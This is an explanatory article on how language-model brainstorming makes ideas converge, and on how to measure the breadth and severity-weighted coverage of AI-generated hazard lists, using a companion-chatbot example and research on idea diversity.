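# Homogenization of ideas in language-model brainstorming and the breadth of AI-generated hazard lists

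## Hazard lists, and what happens when ideas converge

A hazard list is a written list of ways a system or technology could cause harm, which a team makes before deciding what to test for or guard against. For an AI companion chatbot, an app where users talk with a simulated friend or partner, the list might include users withdrawing from real friends and a break-in that exposes intimate conversations. It might also include misuse routes, or ways someone could deliberately use the system to cause harm, such as defrauding lonely people.

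Many people now ask large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, to write hazard lists. Researchers studying brainstorming with these models have found that the ideas are often good individually but similar to one another. A list of a hundred entries may therefore cover far fewer than a hundred distinct hazards. How much this matters depends on how people use the list.

### What a hazard list is for

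The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk identification as the process of finding, recognizing and describing risks. Assessors consult experts and affected communities, start from published taxonomies of risk, or carry out threat modeling, a structured exercise that maps how a harm could come about. Analysis and safeguards then follow for the risks they find.

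AI developers' safety documents show how closely the later steps depend on this one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and European law, names four categories of severe risk: offensive cyber operations; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Staff run evaluations on the specific threats and scenarios identified in threat modeling. They also sort models into tiers by what each model could help someone do, or do on its own. If the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. A threat missed in threat modeling has no evaluation of its own and no tier that describes it.

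Naming a hazard does not guarantee that anyone will test for it. OpenAI treats its harmful manipulation tier as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better for many of those risks than evaluations before release. Still, the company has listed the hazard and attached some response to it. A companion chatbot that slowly isolates its users would not fit easily under any of the four headings, because the framework covers severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths from a single incident. The chatbot's developer needs a hazard list for that product.

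The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has the same structure. It sets out how providers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories first list risks that could stem from the model, drawing on outside research, past incidents and near misses, and information from regulators. They analyze the nature and sources of these risks and decide which are systemic, a legal term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. They then add four risks specified in an appendix, which match OpenAI's four headings. For each identified risk, they write scenarios, gather information, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and continue monitoring after release.

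Everything after the first step applies only to *identified* risks. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes a cycle that providers repeat until the model reaches an acceptable level of risk across all the risks they have identified. The four fixed risks are the minimum, but a hazard missing from the list does not delay a release. Signing the code is voluntary. The signatories on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

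Some safeguards may still reduce hazards that are missing from a list. Bengio and colleagues note that general measures such as staged release and continuous monitoring can reduce some unexpected risks as well as the expected ones. The European code has signatories use incidents and near misses to update their lists, but this correction tends to come late, after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weak points. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks this way does not show that the risks are low, because bugs often escape testers who have limited access or resources.

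### Why people use language models for this step

Organizations traditionally build hazard lists in workshops. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) collected 244 risks from 45 AI practitioners who started from a blank page, an average of between five and six each. They argue that the breadth of the initial list largely determines how good the whole assessment can be, and that workshops are a poor way to get breadth at scale. Organizations often cannot bring representative users, regulators and marginalized groups together, and people who start from nothing tend to focus on obvious problems.

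A language model removes several of these obstacles. It can list fifty candidate hazards in about a minute, and it can go on to five hundred. Its training text includes medicine, contract law, computer security and many ordinary complaints about apps, a range that few workshops could match. Researchers have built tools that use this ability, including Farsight, ExploreGen and AHA!, which generate possible risks from a description of a system. For a small team, the realistic alternative is often a list that one colleague writes in an afternoon.

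Zhou and colleagues object that these tools treat the model as a single expert, and that the results settle on risks that are plausible and severe but generic. When people ask for "AI risks," models often return privacy or bias and miss harms specific to the product, such as when reliance on a chatbot keeps someone from forming relationships offline. Zhou and colleagues make a similar complaint about human participants, who anchor on familiar risks such as privacy and security. A model's list can therefore be narrow but no narrower than the one the team would have written by itself, so anyone judging it needs to know which list it would replace.

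### How a model writes a list

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one according to those probabilities. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts well which token comes next in a very large body of writing. The model therefore tends to list hazards that thousands of articles discuss more often than hazards that few people have described, though it can still reach the rarer ones by combining things it has learned separately.

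Temperature is a setting that makes the less likely tokens more or less probable at the moment of drawing. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to complete the sentence "The main danger of an AI companion is" and that only three words are in play. "Privacy" has a score of 3, "dependence" a score of 2, and "grief," for the loss a user feels when the company closes the service, a score of 0.

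| Temperature | "privacy" | "dependence" | "grief" | Chance that two fresh sessions draw the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 79% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 57% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 42% |

A higher temperature flattens the probabilities and a lower one sharpens them, but the words' ranking by probability never changes. At a temperature of 2, "grief" turns up more than three times as often as at 1, but it is still the least likely of the three. Flattening also raises the probability of words that make no sense in the sentence, but this small example leaves those words out.

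Most chatbots have also gone through preference training, a later stage that makes answers more probable if people or reward models rate them highly. A reward model is a second model trained to predict human ratings, so that developers don't need a person to rate every answer. Preference training accounts for much of a chatbot's helpfulness and tidy manner. It usually scores each answer separately, so the model gets no extra reward for making a second answer different from the first.

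### Where the resemblance arises

Homogenization is the tendency of ideas made with language models to resemble each other more than ideas made by separate people. The comparison with separate people is essential because some overlap is expected. Any two competent hazard lists for a companion chatbot will and should share entries, since the product has the same hazards whoever lists them. Overlap becomes a problem when it exceeds what those common hazards explain. This excess can arise in four places, and fixing it in one may not fix it in another.

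*Within one answer.* When a model writes the thirtieth entry in a list, the first twenty-nine are part of its input. If the early entries concern stolen data, later ones about data become more likely. Early ideas influence people's later ones in a similar way, which psychologists call fixation. When a model repeats an entry, it usually paraphrases it, so the repetition is easy to miss.

*Across repeated runs of one model.* A fresh session isn't influenced by the previous list, but it draws on the same probabilities, so ten runs of one prompt are a poor substitute for asking ten people. The last column of the table shows the effect of repeated runs on a single word. Lennart Meincke, who led a reanalysis of brainstorming experiments at the Wharton business school, told Knowledge at Wharton that repeated sessions naturally give fewer distinct ideas "because they all come from the same underlying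 distribution."

Different companies train their models on overlapping public text and often use similar methods of preference training. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways, so even models that look independent may share weaknesses. They are writing about faults in general, but the concern also applies to brainstorming. If three companies' models all omit a hazard, it may be a shared blind spot, meaning a hazard that several models, or models and their human reviewers, miss for the same reason.

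*Across people who consult the same model.* If five colleagues each ask the same chatbot for hazards in private and get similar lists, their agreement may come from one source rather than five. In an experiment described by Knowledge at Wharton, people invented a toy using a fan and a brick, and several of those who worked with ChatGPT independently gave their toy the same name. The researchers attributed part of the convergence to users typing similar prompts. Each person can end up with a better list than they would have written alone, while the group has fewer hazards to discuss.

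### Diversity, coverage and validity

Suppose a team asks a model for twenty hazards of a companion chatbot. The model lists thieves who steal the chat logs, employees who read intimate messages, a company that sells transcripts to advertisers, a jealous partner who opens the app on an unlocked phone, and sixteen other ways that private conversations could be exposed. Every entry is valid, meaning that it describes a harm the system could really cause, so a reviewer checking them one by one would accept all twenty.

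They are all forms of privacy leak, though. Coverage is the share of important hazards that a list contains. To estimate it, the team needs an independent reference list of known hazards. If the reference list has ten hazards, including privacy leaks, emotional dependence, replies that encourage self-harm, sexual content involving children, and pressure on lonely users to spend money, the team's list has a coverage of one in ten.

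Diversity is how much the items in a list differ from each other. It is the easier property to check, because a team can judge it without a reference list, but it is also easier to inflate. The team could replace half of the privacy entries with minor annoyances, such as the app draining the phone's battery or a user missing a train while typing. The new list would be far more diverse but would make the app almost no safer, because none of the additions is an important hazard.

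A privacy engineer could reasonably count a thief and a prying employee as two hazards, since encryption against outsiders does little about staff who hold the keys. Any coverage figure therefore depends on how finely the reference list is divided. But the list of twenty has no entry on self-harm, however finely privacy is divided.

Ordinary review does not catch this problem. According to Zhou and colleagues, assessors mostly rate risks by likelihood and severity, a habit they inherited from fields such as safety engineering and finance, and rarely make novelty or diversity of perspective an explicit goal. Because those ratings apply to one entry at a time, a list of twenty likely and severe privacy leaks would score very well even though it covers only one kind of hazard.

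### The best idea and the missing hazard

Most research on brainstorming with models concerns product ideas, stories or creative puzzles, and its lessons need some adjustment before they apply to hazards. A company looking for a new product can build only one or two of the ideas on its list. Roughly speaking, the value of the list is the quality of its best entry:

$$V_{\text{product}} = \max_{i \in L} q_i$$

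Here *L* is the list and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the quality of idea *i*. Ninety-nine near-copies of an excellent idea only waste some reading time.

A safety team is in a different position, because the hazards it failed to list can hurt it. If hazard *h* has probability *p<sub>h</sub>* and would do harm *s<sub>h</sub>*, the expected harm that the list leaves unaddressed is

$$H_{\text{missed}} = \sum_{h \notin L} p_h s_h$$

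where the sum runs over everything that is *not* on the list. A better description of the stolen chat logs does not reduce this sum, and neither does a twenty-first privacy entry. Only a hazard that was missing before can reduce it. The formula is generous in one respect, since it treats a listed hazard as one that the team has dealt with, and teams do not always get that far.

Convergence does hurt product teams. Christian Terwiesch, a Wharton professor who worked on the reanalysis, told Knowledge at Wharton that anyone who relies on ChatGPT as their only creative adviser will "soon run out of ideas." A narrower spread also lowers the chance that one idea will be exceptional, though a model that raises the average quality of ideas can offset some or all of that loss. A safety team benefits much less from a higher average. A product manager can also judge whether the best idea on the list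 is good enough, but a safety team cannot inspect a hazard that is missing from its list.

A safety team needs a list that is short enough to act on and includes the serious hazards, which may not be the ones that come up most often. Suppose that ten familiar hazards each have a 50% chance of occurring in a given year and would each do 10 units of harm, while one unfamiliar hazard has a 0.1% chance and would do 100,000. The expected harm is 50 units from the ten familiar hazards together and 100 from the unfamiliar one. A list of only the familiar hazards would cover ten of the eleven but miss two-thirds of the expected harm.

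## Measuring how broad a list is

A team can check a list for gaps in five steps. It merges duplicates, groups the entries into distinct hazards, measures how spread out they are, compares them with a reference list, and weights the result by severity. Each step involves choices that affect the result, so two teams can measure the same list differently.

In this invented example, a model has written 40 entries for the companion chatbot, and a reviewer has sorted them into 10 hazards. The reviewer also has a reference list of 25 known hazards, each with a severity weight of 1, 3 or 10.

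| Hazard | Entries | Severity weight on the reference list |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy leaks | 13 | 3 |
| Emotional dependence | 9 | 3 |
| Bad medical advice | 6 | 3 |
| Withdrawal from friends and family | 4 | 3 |
| Sexual content reaching children | 2 | 10 |
| Pressure to spend money | 2 | 1 |
| Replies that encourage self-harm | 1 | 10 |
| Fraud against lonely users | 1 | 3 |
| Grief when the service closes | 1 | not listed |
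| Imitating a dead relative against the family's wishes | 1 | not listed |

### Merging duplicates

Model output needs some cleaning before anyone can count the ideas in it. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how well models generate ideas, drops any text before the first list item, keeps only the final list when an answer contains several, and deletes ideas of five words or fewer. It also removes answers in which a model refused a task with a negative word in it.

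Two of these rules are risky for hazard lists. "Grief when the service closes" has five words, so the length rule would delete one of the two new hazards on the list. Refusals also matter more, because every item is negative and a model may refuse to discuss some of the most serious ones. The reviewer should record each refusal and ask a person to fill in that part.

Duplicates are entries that describe the same scenario in different words, such as "hackers steal the chat logs" and "a data breach exposes conversations." The reviewer can merge their text but should record how many there were. Without that count, the example would look like ten equally common hazards, and readers could not tell that more than half of the entries concerned privacy or dependence. Statisticians can also use the count to estimate how many hazards are still unseen.

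Software can look for duplicates using embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is near 1 when the model places the texts close together in meaning. Choosing a threshold is difficult. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a large study of how much models' answers resemble each other, treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed answers from that study and picked out pairs that answered one prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median of about 0.11.

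Every entry in a hazard list answers the same prompt, so even unrelated hazards look similar. Merging every pair with a similarity score above 0.8 could therefore delete real hazards. It is safer to set the threshold using pairs from the list that a person has judged, and to have someone review any merge that would remove a hazard with only one entry.

### Grouping entries into hazards

A person who groups the entries by hand needs a rule for how finely to divide them. One reasonable rule is to put two entries together when the same safeguard would deal with both. By that rule, the thirteen privacy entries are three hazards: outside theft, prying staff and the sale of transcripts. The reviewer in the example used a coarser rule. Either is defensible, as long as the reviewer uses the same rule for every list in a comparison.

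Clustering algorithms automatically group entries whose embeddings are close together. Different algorithms find very different numbers of groups in the same entries. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 model-written metaphors on each of twelve topics and ran three kinds of algorithm on them. One found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17, and the third 4 to 23.

Some clustering algorithms also discard small groups as noise. An algorithm that required at least five entries per cluster could keep only the entries on privacy, dependence and medical advice from the example. It would then drop the entries on self-harm and on sexual content reaching children, the two most severe hazards on the list.

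In *StructSim*, a method for comparing design ideas, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set the distance threshold so that the closest 5% of pairs fall below it, which adapts the threshold to the subject. But if a team applied this rule to each list separately, a list of forty privacy leaks would be divided by finer distinctions and could end up with as many clusters as a much broader list. It would be better to pool the lists before clustering them.

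A language model can also do the sorting, using the text itself instead of comparing vectors. Yang and colleagues warn that such judges can give different answers from run to run, or when the items are reordered. Schaeffer and colleagues raise the more serious objection that using a language model to rate the similarity of model-written text is circular, because these judges tend to favor text like their own. In a hazard list, a judge with the same tendencies as the generator might sort grief under emotional dependence, so grief would not be counted as a new hazard.

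Jiang and colleagues found that model judges matched human ratings less well on answers where people's preferences differed. They tested ratings of quality rather than decisions about whether two entries are the same, but people also disagree about whether attachment to a chatbot is a harm. A person can check the model's labels by sorting a random sample without seeing them and then comparing the results. People can be consistent on similar questions. Yang and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.876 out of 1 when engineers rated how new each idea was compared with an existing set.

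### Measuring the spread

Once the entries are in groups, the simplest measure of diversity is the number of groups, which is ten here. The effective number of hazards also takes into account how evenly the entries fall among them. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of entries in hazard *k*, and there are *K* hazards, it is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

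If every hazard had the same number of entries, the effective number would equal *K*. In the example, the entropy is 1.88, so the effective number is about 6.6, meaning the list is as diverse as one spread evenly over about 6.6 hazards.

Ecologists use a family of such measures, called Hill numbers, that differ in how much weight they give to rare species. For this list, the plain count is 10 and the entropy version is 6.6. A third version, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives rare items still less weight and is 5.1. A safety team should always report the plain count, because a hazard is on the list whether it has one entry or thirteen.

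The effective number depends on how the reviewer groups the entries. If the reviewer splits the privacy entries into six on theft, four on staff and three on selling data, the figure rises from 6.6 to 9.3 though the list is the same. It also depends on how the reviewer counts entries that contain several ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 750 answers that gave metaphors about time, and 132 of them offered several metaphors. Counting every metaphor gave an effective number of 6.23, while counting only the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor gave 1.86.

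Other measures skip the grouping and work directly on embeddings. Let *e<sub>i</sub>* be the vector for entry *i*, *s<sub>ij</sub>* the cosine similarity of entries *i* and *j*, and *n* the number of entries. The average pairwise cosine similarity is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}$$

Similarity to the centroid compares each entry with the average of all the others:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(e_i, \mu_{-i}), \qquad \mu_{-i} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} e_j$$

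Lower values of both mean more diversity. The third measure uses distances, *d<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 − *s<sub>ij</sub>*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the entries with the smallest total distance, and its mean edge length is

$$\bar{m} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{(i,j) \in \text{MST}} d_{ij}$$

Here a higher value means more diversity. In a study of product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) used all three measures because each has limitations.

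Average pairwise similarity, the most common measure, can give the same score to a list that repeats two ideas and a list of forty different ones. Suppose a list has twenty near-identical privacy entries and twenty near-identical battery complaints, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them. The average over all pairs is 0.49, the same as for a list of forty different hazards that each have a similarity of 0.49 to every other. The centroid measure also gives these two lists the same score.

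The Vendi Score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), does separate them. It is a similarity-based form of the effective number. To compute it, arrange the similarities in an *n* × *n* table *K* with ones on the diagonal, divide the table by *n*, and find its eigenvalues *λ<sub>1</sub>* to *λ<sub>n</sub>*. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares:

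$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score runs from 1, when all the entries are identical, to *n*, when they have nothing in common. The two-topic list scores 3.6 and the list of forty different hazards scores 12.4.

The Vendi Score can also be calculated from groups and their shares instead of single entries. If the groups have no similarity to each other, the result is the ordinary effective number, 6.6 in the example, and any similarity between groups lowers it. Amey Pasarkar and Dieng extended the other Hill numbers to account for similarity in the same way in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023).

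Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested measures like these on sets of 10,000 items, varying the number of categories, how evenly items fell among them, and how far apart the categories were. Average pairwise distance did fairly well on simulated data, but on Wikipedia sentences its correlation with the true diversity ranking fell to about half, and they advise against using it. They recommend a measure based on the minimum spanning tree, or each item's average distance to its nearest neighbor, for judging the number of categories. Their top all-round choice is graph entropy, which measures how evenly each item's distances to the others are spread, followed by the Vendi Score.

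Those results come from sets far larger than a hazard list, so they are only a guide. A safety team cares mostly about the number of hazards and much less about how evenly the entries are spread. It should also compare lists of the same length, sampling at random from the longer one if necessary, because totals such as the tree's total length grow with the list, and the mean edge length tends to shrink as more entries fill the same space.

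### Does embedding similarity capture substance?

All the embedding measures rely on texts with similar vectors having similar content, but wording affects the vectors too. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an example from fitness products. Two people suggested eating more fruit every day in different words, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A model suggested a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. On the Vendi Score, the two versions of the human idea would count as 1.86 distinct ideas and the two different products as only 1.51.

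Deng and colleagues replaced embeddings with a measure that sorts ideas into categories. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) describes a similar decision to drop an embedding-based score because it was too sensitive to word choice. This sensitivity could make model-written hazard lists look narrower than they are, because models write in a uniform style.

Terwiesch and colleagues tested how much of the effect is style. They had a language model rewrite 400 product ideas, half from students and half from GPT-4, in the same neutral tone and at about the original length, then measured similarity again. The similarity gap between the students' ideas and GPT-4's shrank from 0.193 to 0.154 for ideas that GPT-4 wrote without examples, and from 0.207 to 0.186 for ideas it wrote after seeing good ones. Wording therefore accounted for at most about 20% of the gap in the first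 case and 10% in the second. The rewriting model may have changed some of the substance, and the researchers checked for this with the same kind of embedding.

Yang and colleagues found less reassuring results when they showed twelve engineers a source idea and two variants and asked which variant was closer to the source. In 233 cases, a majority picked one of the two. The best embedding method agreed with the majority in 56% of these cases, when chance would give 50%. Their own method, in which a language model first breaks each idea into its purpose, mechanism and implementation, agreed in 87%. Models had written all the ideas, so a difference between human and machine style cannot explain the errors.

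When only one variant kept the main mechanism and both changed the details, embeddings agreed with the engineers at least 94% of the time. When both variants kept the main mechanism but only one kept a secondary function, agreement fell to 14% or less. This fits with the rewriting test. Embeddings can detect large differences in topic, so they can compare big pools of ideas, but they are unreliable for judging whether two related ideas are the same. On a chatbot list, they would probably separate privacy leaks from self-harm, but they might not separate emotional dependence from withdrawal from friends.

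A team that uses embeddings should therefore rewrite every entry in one plain style first, and use the same embedding model throughout. Su and colleagues found that average pairwise distance tracked the number of categories reasonably well with one embedding model and poorly with two others. It also helps to choose several measures before seeing any results, as *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) did, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterward.

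### Comparing with a reference list

The measures so far concern diversity. For coverage, the simplest is recall, the share of a reference list *G* that also appears in the list *L*:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|L \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Eight of the ten hazards in the example are among the 25 on the reference list, so recall is 8/25, or 32%. The other two are not on the list. A person has to judge whether such entries are real hazards or padding, and report the number of real ones alongside recall.

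Suppose a second model also writes forty entries, spread evenly over twenty hazards. Five of the hazards are on the reference list: privacy leaks, emotional dependence, pressure to spend money and two other minor ones. The other fifteen are nuisances such as a drained battery, misspelled names and alerts during meetings.

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 40 | 40 |
| Distinct hazards | 10 | 20 |
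| Effective number | 6.6 | 20 |
| Hazards on the reference list | 8 | 5 |
| Recall | 32% | 20% |
| Severity-weighted recall | 40% | 10% |

The second list is about three times as diverse as the first but has much lower recall, so if the team had measured only diversity, it would have chosen the worse list.

Recall depends on what counts as a match. An entry that only mentions "harm to mental health" could match dependence, self-harm, grief and several other hazards. If the reviewer accepted such an entry for four more hazards on the reference list, the first list's recall would rise to 12/25, or 48%, though the team would have learned almost nothing. A stricter rule would require each entry to describe how the harm comes about and let it match only one reference hazard. The reference list must also come from a source other than the model under test, or the comparison won't reveal the hazards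 that the model misses.

Embeddings can also estimate coverage without any decisions about matches. For each reference hazard *h*, find the distance to the closest entry on the list. The mean and maximum nearest-neighbor distances are

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{h \in G} \min_{i \in L} d_{hi}, \qquad d_{\max} = \max_{h \in G} \, \min_{i \in L} d_{hi}$$

Terwiesch and colleagues used these two measures to test how well a model's ideas covered 200 product ideas from students. Lower values mean better coverage. But the mean can fall when the model writes a fourteenth privacy entry that uses the reference list's wording. The maximum depends only on the reference hazard farthest from any generated entry, which may just have an unusual description. Adding entries can't worsen either measure, so longer lists have an advantage. A short distance also doesn't prove that two entries match, since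 different ideas in the pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues examined were typically only about 0.3 apart.

### Weighting by severity

Plain recall treats a foul-mouthed reply and encouragement to self-harm as equally important. Severity-weighted recall gives each reference hazard a weight *w<sub>h</sub>*, ideally its probability multiplied by the harm it would do:

$$\text{Weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{h \in L \cap G} w_h}{\sum_{h \in G} w_h}$$

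Suppose the reference list has five hazards of weight 10, ten of weight 3 and ten of weight 1, for a total of 90. The first list's eight hazards add up to 36, so its weighted recall is 40%. The second list has two hazards of weight 3 and three of weight 1, which gives 9 out of 90, or 10%.

A list with eight of these hazards could score anywhere from 9% to 66%, depending on which eight they were. If the reviewer had deleted the one entry on self-harm as an outlier, plain recall would have dropped by only four points, but weighted recall by eleven.

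The weights are judgments, and they are least reliable for rare disasters, where a wrong guess about probability can outweigh everything else on the list. Teams can recalculate with a second set of weights to see whether the lists' ranking changes. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) presents another way to combine value and variety, building a quality score for each item into the Vendi Score. A team could use severity as the quality score, but hazards missing from the list would still have no effect on the result.

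New hazards don't count in this calculation until someone adds them to the reference list. If the reviewer accepts grief and the imitation of dead relatives as real hazards, the reference list grows to 27, and the first list's plain recall rises from 32% to 37%. The second list, which has neither, falls from 20% to 19%. Whenever the reference list changes, the team has to rescore every list before comparing them.

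## What models produce when simply asked, and why it is narrow

Someone who wants a hazard list can type one plain request, such as "list the risks of an AI companion chatbot," and work from the answer. Researchers have tested plain requests many times by comparing models' answers with people's answers and with those of other models.

### Better ideas, less variety

In an early test, Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran an online experiment in which some writers got ideas for short stories from a language model. Evaluators rated those writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. The stories were also more similar to each other than stories by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each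 writer gains from using the model but writers together produce a narrower range of stories.

The same pattern appeared in data that Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung had collected to study individual creativity. In 2024 they ran six randomized experiments on small tasks, such as thinking of a gift or a new use for an old item. Some participants could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, while others could use web search or had no help. Judges rated the ChatGPT group's answers as more creative, by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations depending on the comparison. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the original code on the original data in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* and got the same main results.

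In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch used Lee and Chung's data to measure how much different participants' ideas resembled each other. According to *New in Nature*, a notice from the Mack Institute, their research center at Wharton, ChatGPT narrowed the range of ideas in all five experiments, and the drop was significant in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. In the most extreme case, participants had to invent a toy made from a brick and a fan, using ChatGPT, their own ideas, or their own ideas plus web searches. Axios reported in *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (2025) that 94% of the ideas in the ChatGPT group overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle." The ideas people had without ChatGPT were all unique.

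Lee and Chung published a reply in 2025. Terwiesch and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the reanalysis, cite it when they concede that the original tasks were everyday ones, far from business problems, and were meant to assess individual creativity rather than variety across a group. The data are therefore of little use for judging groups that set out to cover different ground, but they are relevant to colleagues who each consult the same chatbot alone.

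Terwiesch and colleagues also compared GPT-4's ideas with students' ideas. They randomly selected 200 ideas that 50 MBA students had proposed in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, for physical products that college students could buy for $50 or less. They gave GPT-4 the same request and collected 100 ideas, then another 100 after showing it six ideas that had scored well in earlier classes. The average cosine similarity was 0.221 among the students' ideas and 0.414 among GPT-4's, or 0.428 when GPT-4 had seen the examples. Most of that gap remained after the rewriting test. When the researchers flattened the embeddings onto a map of 35 squares, the students' ideas covered 20 squares and GPT-4's covered 16, a smaller difference than the averages suggest.

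Potential customers rated all 400 ideas, and GPT-4 had written 35 of the top 40. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. A company could conclude that the ideas GPT-4 missed were mostly hard to sell, but a safety team still has to worry about the hazards a model misses.

To see whether the result was general, Terwiesch and colleagues added data from three earlier studies, for a total of five datasets. In the table, higher numbers mean less variety, and a range covers several ways of prompting the model.

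| Task | Average similarity, people's ideas | Average similarity, models' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Products for college students | 0.221 | 0.414–0.428 (GPT-4) |
| Unmet needs in reusing and recycling materials | 0.254 | 0.448–0.642 (GPT-4) |
| Solutions to those needs | 0.382 | 0.559–0.678 (GPT-4) |
| Consequences of an imagined event | 0.112 | 0.270 (GPT-4) |
| Unusual uses for everyday objects | 0.172 | 0.190 (GPT-3) |

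The models' ideas were significantly less diverse in every row, and two other measures of diversity gave the same result in all 32 comparisons. In the two tasks closest to listing hazards, finding unmet needs and working out the consequences of an event, the models' ideas were 1.8 to 2.5 times as similar to each other as people's were. The gap was much smaller for everyday objects, so it depends heavily on the task or the model. None of the five datasets includes a model newer than GPT-4.

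### The same answers from different companies

Unlike those experiments, which compared people with one company's models, Jiang and colleagues compared many companies' models with each other. They selected 26,070 open-ended queries (those with many reasonable answers) from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 15% of these queries asked for brainstorming or ideas. The researchers chose 100 queries and drew 50 answers to each from 25 models, at a temperature of 1 and with the least likely words cut off.

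Individual models gave similar answers when asked the same query repeatedly. In 79% of pairs of model and query, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Different models' answers also resembled each other, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82, and sometimes shared exact wording. When asked for a description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our." Jiang and colleagues also identified the 50 most similar answers to each query, which came from about eight different models.

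Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time." On a two-dimensional map, the 1,250 answers formed one large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver." Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this description. In answers from 43 of the same models, they found one dominant comparison and many rare ones, with 90.2% comparing time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

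Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Jiang and colleagues collected no answers from people. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so people might make that comparison just as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from chatbots. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. The 50 most similar answers would come from one model if every model wrote differently, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

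Some of the similarity remains after these corrections. Jiang and colleagues' pairs were still 1.9 to 3.1 times as likely to have a similarity above 0.8 as pairs of answers that gave different ideas to the same prompt. The result also holds for newer models. Among 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% of the answers about time mentioned a river, and the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805.

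In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compares models with people on much simpler questions. He gave 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," and ran each prompt eight times. Because he counted exact matches, the results do not depend on embeddings. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

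Parikh could compare these answers with a survey of American undergraduates from around 2004 for 20 of the categories. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers, while the students' most common answer made up 36% of theirs. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. For the 14 categories with full survey data, he also calculated the effective number of answers, giving each model one vote. It was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

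The comparison is inexact because the students listed as many items as they could and Parikh used only the first. One exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States while the models' answers varied among Japan, France, Canada and others.

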